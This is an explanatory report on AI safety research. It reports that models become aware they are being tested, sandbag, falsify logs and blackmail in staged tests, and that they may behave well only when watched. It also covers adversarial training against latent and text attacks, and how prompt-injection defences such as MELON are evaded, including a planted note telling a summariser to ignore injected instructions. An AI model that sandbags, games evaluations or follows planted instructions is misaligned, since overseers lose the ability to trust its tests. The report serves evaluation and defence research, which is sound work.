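Contrived training data is not the only source of test awareness, so leaving it out may not solve the problem. Anthropic never trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, on anything resembling a honeypot. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that an early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but that the rate rose to about the same level by the end of training. Anthropic suspects that it encouraged this by teaching the model to think about the motives behind a user's request.

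Awareness of being tested seemed to matter less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose slightly on the blackmail test and not at all on the sabotage and framing tests. In Anthropic's broader audits, suppressing random directions had a similar but weaker effect. The comparison between the models is rough because the directions and tests differed, but it supports leaving honeypots out of training.

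Training in ordinary skills can also increase a model's awareness of being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines an OpenAI run with no safety training, during which the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for any reasoning about scoring or monitoring that happens outside a task's story. Such reasoning helps a model earn reward on many tasks, so training can favour it even when no scenario involves a moral choice.

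They warn that a model could then pass alignment training by working out what the scenario rewards instead of adopting the intended principles. o3's results between the end of that run and its release were mixed. On a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test about sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the drop in metagaming on the first test is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down.

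Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses from real use, but it was far more common in the staged tests. A model whose good behaviour depended on metagaming would seldom have that protection in deployment.

Other research finds weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed their answers little, if at all. It also cites work in which the effect of awareness on safety varied between models in size and even direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined represent tests and real use differently in at least some layers, though this doesn't mean that they act on the difference. Summerfield and colleagues make the related point that sorting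 transcripts into tests and real conversations isn't the same as realising that one is being tested.

Figures for newer models are hard to interpret. According to the trade outlet Forkast (2026), Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognize tests less often, or it may only mention them less often. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes rates of test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

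### Teaching reasons instead

The most efficient training data in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment consisted of advice conversations, with no honeypots. In each example, a user rather than the model faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. The model has no tools and nothing to gain, and it gives the user thoughtful advice.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. It also improved results on an older version of Anthropic's broad audit, which the near-copies had not done. The quality of the advice was crucial. A model had rewritten each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19% instead of about 1%.

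Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Making ordinary safety training more varied, by adding unused tools and more complex instructions, also made behaviour on the honeypots improve faster.

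These results give developers a reason to keep honeypots for testing and train on something else. But they come from one company's models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the methods work. Training on the specification in the anti-scheming experiment also taught principles, but through contrived scenarios, and it had a large effect on new tests. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model and measured the result in ordinary use.

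### Making the scenarios realistic

Removing the signs that a test is staged would address the cause of the problem. AISI built a more realistic software environment for its tests of research sabotage. The team ran both its test scenarios and a set of real deployment tasks in the new environment and a standard one, to measure how well models could tell tests from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

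OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate before release how a new model will behave. It tracks 20 categories of bad behaviour. Using real conversations avoids most signs that a test is staged, but it can't show how a model would respond to temptations that users haven't yet put in front of one.

Making the test more realistic may not be enough, because the temptation itself can cue the model to think about being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two versions of the sandbagging test, both of which told the model that it was in an evaluation. In one, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform.

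AISI expects some of this awareness to be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test no matter how convincing the details are.

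## How to measure whether an impossible attack is worth training on

Studies of impossible attacks often leave out a comparison that would show whether the attack helped. Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak experiment on Llama 3 did not include a model trained only on embedding attacks, and Chen and colleagues tested their embedding-trained models only against fixed text attacks. A developer can avoid these gaps by training four models that differ only in the attack.

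### Four training runs

All four runs start from the same model and use the same harmful requests, ordinary conversations and loss function. Each gets the same amount of computation, including that used to search for attacks.

| Training run | Change to the harmful requests | What the run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | How much the data and the loss achieve by themselves |
| Random perturbations | Noise in the same layers as the impossible attack, with the same norm | Whether the search for a harmful direction matters |
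| Possible attacks | Rewording found by a search over text | What realistic attacks achieve with the same computation |
| Impossible attacks | Embeddings, activations or weights altered by a search | Whether the method does better than the other three |

The no-attack run is worth including because its result is hard to guess. Training without attacks gave almost no protection against GCG in the experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, but it gave most of the protection against several attacks on Llama 3.

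Both runs should get equal computation, because the main appeal of relaxation is that it saves computation. A text search may be so slow that the possible-attack run gets through only a few hundred attacked prompts while the impossible-attack run gets through tens of thousands. A developer who also wants to know which attack the model learns more from per example can repeat the comparison with equal numbers of examples, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did. The search over text should target the current version of the model throughout training. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that training image classifiers on attacks prepared in advance soon failed against adaptive attackers.

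The closest precedent is the 2024 work by Casper and colleagues, who compared input, latent and random perturbations at several budgets. To keep their image test separate from training, they removed the two attacks in a suite of 20 that most resembled their training attacks. But they didn't train any of their language models on typed attacks. A developer who tries several hidden layers, as they did, should choose between them with a separate set of attacks, because picking the best layer on the final test will overstate how well the method works.

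### What to test

The main test should use attacks that someone could carry out on the deployed system. The developer should run a new search for these attacks against each finished model, with a search method and a set of requests that were not used in training. Chen and colleagues did this when they tested SecPO, training a new attacker model against each defended model.

Measuring utility requires two tests. One uses ordinary tasks with the deployed product's chat template, tools and normal answer length. The other uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

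Small tests can't separate the four models. If two models' true attack success rates are both near 30%, a test with 40 requests can easily show a gap of up to 20 points by chance. With 1,000 requests, that gap shrinks to about 4 points. Each model also needs to be trained several times with different random seeds, because over-refusal varied widely between MixAT models that differed only in their seed.

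### Reading the results

The strengths of different attacks have no common unit, so nobody can say how many attempts at rewording a prompt equal a change of size 6 to a hidden layer. The developer should therefore train models against each kind of attack at several strengths and plot every model's utility against its robustness. The fair comparison is between models with equal utility, whatever their training budgets.

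All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Training | Strength | Adaptive text attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 62% | 81% | 95% |
| Random perturbations | Medium | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Possible attacks | Medium | 33% | 79% | 89% |
| Impossible attacks | Low | 47% | 81% | 94% |
| Impossible attacks | Medium | 26% | 80% | 90% |
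| Impossible attacks | High | 22% | 66% | 55% |

These results would justify training on the impossible attack at medium strength. It beats the possible attack on all three measures, and neither the data nor random noise explains the gain. High strength would be a mistake, because it stops only 4 more attacks in 100 and makes the model refuse nearly half of the harmless look-alikes.

Whether the medium setting is worth its small loss depends on how common attacks are. Suppose users send 100 harmless look-alikes for every attack. For every 100 attacks, training at that setting then prevents 36 that would otherwise have succeeded and causes 500 more refusals of harmless requests, or about 14 per prevented attack. That may be acceptable if the attackers want help with a biological weapon, but probably not if they want rude jokes.

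Any of three changes to the table would reverse the verdict. If the no-attack model had let through only 28% of attacks, nearly all the improvement would be due to the refusal examples. If random perturbations had reached 28%, the developer could skip the search. If possible attacks had brought the rate down to 10% with the same utility, the developer would do better to use the computation on text attacks. Even then, a fifth model trained on both kinds of attack would be worth trying, since combinations did best against jailbreaks.

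The clearest reason to reject the method would be a trained model that resists changes to its activations but still gives way to 62% of typed attacks, as it did before training. A higher rate would mean the training had done harm. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) found this pattern in image classifiers. Adversarial training further lowered their performance on pictures with natural changes. Training on elastic distortions, by contrast, improved performance against adversarial changes and most other natural ones.

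### Choosing the strength with a budget of uncertainty

Trying every attack strength would take too much computation, so the developer needs a sensible range to start from. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. They tried scaling the size limit to each neuron's normal variation, because some neurons vary much more than others, but saw no clear difference in the results.

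*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004), an operations research paper, helps with part of the problem. It considers how cautious a planner should be when many quantities are uncertain. Planning for all of them to take their worst values at once is safe but wasteful. Instead, the planner chooses a number Γ, called the budget of uncertainty, and protects against any Γ of the quantities taking their worst values together.

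One of their examples is a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable cargo that stays within a weight limit. There are 200 items with expected weights between 20 and 29, and each may turn out up to 10% lighter or heavier. The limit b is 4,000. If xᵢ is 1 for a packed item and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its expected weight and ŵᵢ is its largest possible excess, the load must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i x_i\;+\;\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\;\sum_{i\in S}\hat w_i x_i\;\le\; b$$

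The second sum is the spare capacity needed in case the worst set S of up to Γ items is overweight. (When Γ isn't a whole number, one further item counts in part.) These are some of their results:

| Γ | Upper bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the cargo | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,592 | 0% |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.6% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
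| 200 | 0% | 5,283 | 5.5% |

With no protection, a load planned to exactly meet the weight limit will exceed it about half the time. Full protection means keeping about 364 units of capacity free. Protecting against 36.8 overweight items means keeping at most about 107 units free, which lowers the risk of exceeding the limit to 0.57% and loses less than a third as much value as full protection.

In adversarial training, Γ could limit how many tokens, layers or neurons the adversary may change at full strength. Jermyn suggests a similar limit, letting the adversary edit only 10% of a layer. Sometimes Γ follows directly from the threat model. For example, if an agent reads ten documents and an attacker could plausibly plant two, Γ is 2. Training with all ten under the attacker's control would teach the agent to ignore its documents.

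The probabilities in the table don't apply to an attacker, because they assume that the weights vary independently and that heavy and light items partly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses all the changes together to do the most damage. The load is still guaranteed to be safe if no more than Γ items are overweight, whichever items they are. The developer has to replace the probability column with measured success rates of adaptive attacks, then look for the point where more protection starts to require large sacrifices.

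No threat model specifies how far an adversary should be allowed to move hidden activations. A reasonable starting point is to measure how far successful text attacks move the activations in each layer, then try budgets from about half that distance to twice it. If the adversary still wins however long training continues, the budget is too large, as with the Surgeon, the adversary in *Latent Adversarial Training*.

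### Using impossible attacks as a test

Searching for strong text attacks against every model in the sweep is slow. Attacks on activations or weights take much less computation, so it would help if their success predicted the success of text attacks. Casper proposed in a 2024 talk that it might, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

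"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B. It tested 65 models, made up of eight versions saved during each method's training run and one published TAR model. It tried to bring the knowledge back with five text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six tampering attacks, which altered embeddings or hidden activations, removed 15% of the weights, or fine-tuned the model on harmless text or biology papers. The attacks on embeddings and hidden activations each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took up to 25,600 forward passes.

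Models vulnerable to embedding attacks, latent attacks, weight removal or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers came closer to giving an upper limit on how much knowledge text attacks could recover. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

For a harder check, team members at the UK AI Security Institute used a text attack that they kept hidden from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. But the correlations were weaker, and clear only for weight removal and harmless fine-tuning. Embedding and latent attacks, which developers most often use in training, were therefore less informative about a new attack.

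Prediction also failed in other places:

- On a different test of biology knowledge, most of the correlations were weak.
- Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst text attack, from 0.77 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but gave no consistent improvement in predicting the average one.
- Among nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, there was no clear correlation between tampering and the best of the five text attacks. Tampering did correlate with a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

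The 65 models also aren't independent data points, as Che and colleagues warn. Eight versions from one training run have much in common, so the effective sample is smaller than 65.

An upper limit can be too high to be useful. The table shows the accuracy of the best version from some of the methods on the hazardous biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The last column is the MT-Bench score for ordinary answers, out of 10.

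| Method | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent attacks | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering recovered nearly everything from the circuit-breaking model, while the text attacks recovered almost nothing. RMU looks better than circuit breaking under tampering but worse under text attacks. A developer who used only the tampering results to choose between the two methods for a web-only chatbot would pick RMU, even though it did worse against the attacks users can carry out.

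### Why a good predictor may be a bad training target

Even a perfect record of prediction wouldn't show that training against the predictor helps. Suppose each model has some general weakness s that every attack can exploit, a weakness u that only impossible attacks can exploit, and a weakness v that only possible attacks can exploit:

$$\text{impossible attack success}=s+u,\qquad \text{possible attack success}=s+v$$

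If s, u and v vary independently across models, with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the correlation between the two success rates is 4/5, or 0.8. Training against the impossible attack lowers s + u, but it can do so by lowering u alone, which leaves the possible attack as successful as before. The same objection applies to the 0.99 correlation on Gemma.

Che and colleagues' results hint at this. Latent attack success was one of their useful predictors, but RMU with latent attacks in training did worse against the best text attack than plain RMU (39% versus 34%). The comparison isn't clean, because the version with latent attacks had also unlearned less to begin with (32% versus 26%). TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, resisted tampering far better than the other methods, but it did no better than circuit breaking against text attacks, and the resulting model could barely write fluently.

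The four training runs avoid the problem because they change the training and then measure the possible attack directly. Tampering can still save work during the sweep, for instance by helping to choose which models to run a full text search on, but the result shouldn't depend on it.

### When the test attacks are too weak

A weak text attack can make any of the four models look safe. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

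Weak tests also hide differences between defences. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama, fixed attacks succeeded about equally often against Meta-SecAlign (1.8%) and SecPO trained with strong attacks (1.4%), but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against Meta-SecAlign.

An attack needs to account for how the defence works. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs an agent twice, the second time with an instruction only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of a planted instruction. An automated search with no information about this method still succeeded 76% of the time. When the search was given a description of the defence, it began adding a note that told any system summarising the file to ignore the planted instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

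The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with up to 800 attempts, Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model. Half of the successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign needed 53 attempts or more, so a limit of 53 would have cut its measured rate to about 39%. The defense mostly made the attacks slower, raising the average successful attack from 26 attempts to 109 and its cost from $0.88 to $5.92.

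Automated searches can miss attacks that people find. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Scoring can also introduce errors. The usual rule on the SEP benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the answer, even as part of a longer word, so an answer containing "indicate" counts as a success when the word is "cat". Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes. They instead required nine out of nine votes from three judge models, which produced no errors on the same answers. An attack can also fool a judge model, so people still need to read some answers by hand.

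The developer can check whether the test attacks are strong enough by running them on the no-attack model. If an attack rarely succeeds even there, its failure against the other three models is little evidence that they are robust. The developer should also keep adding attempts until the success rates level off, and include attacks that don't rely on gradients, since training can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness.

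Passing all of this wouldn't prove that a model is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that passing a test shows only that the test failed to break the defence, and that developers shouldn't treat the paper's attacks as a target to train against. Keeping one attack secret from the people who train the models, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the study by Che and colleagues, makes it harder to train against the test by accident.
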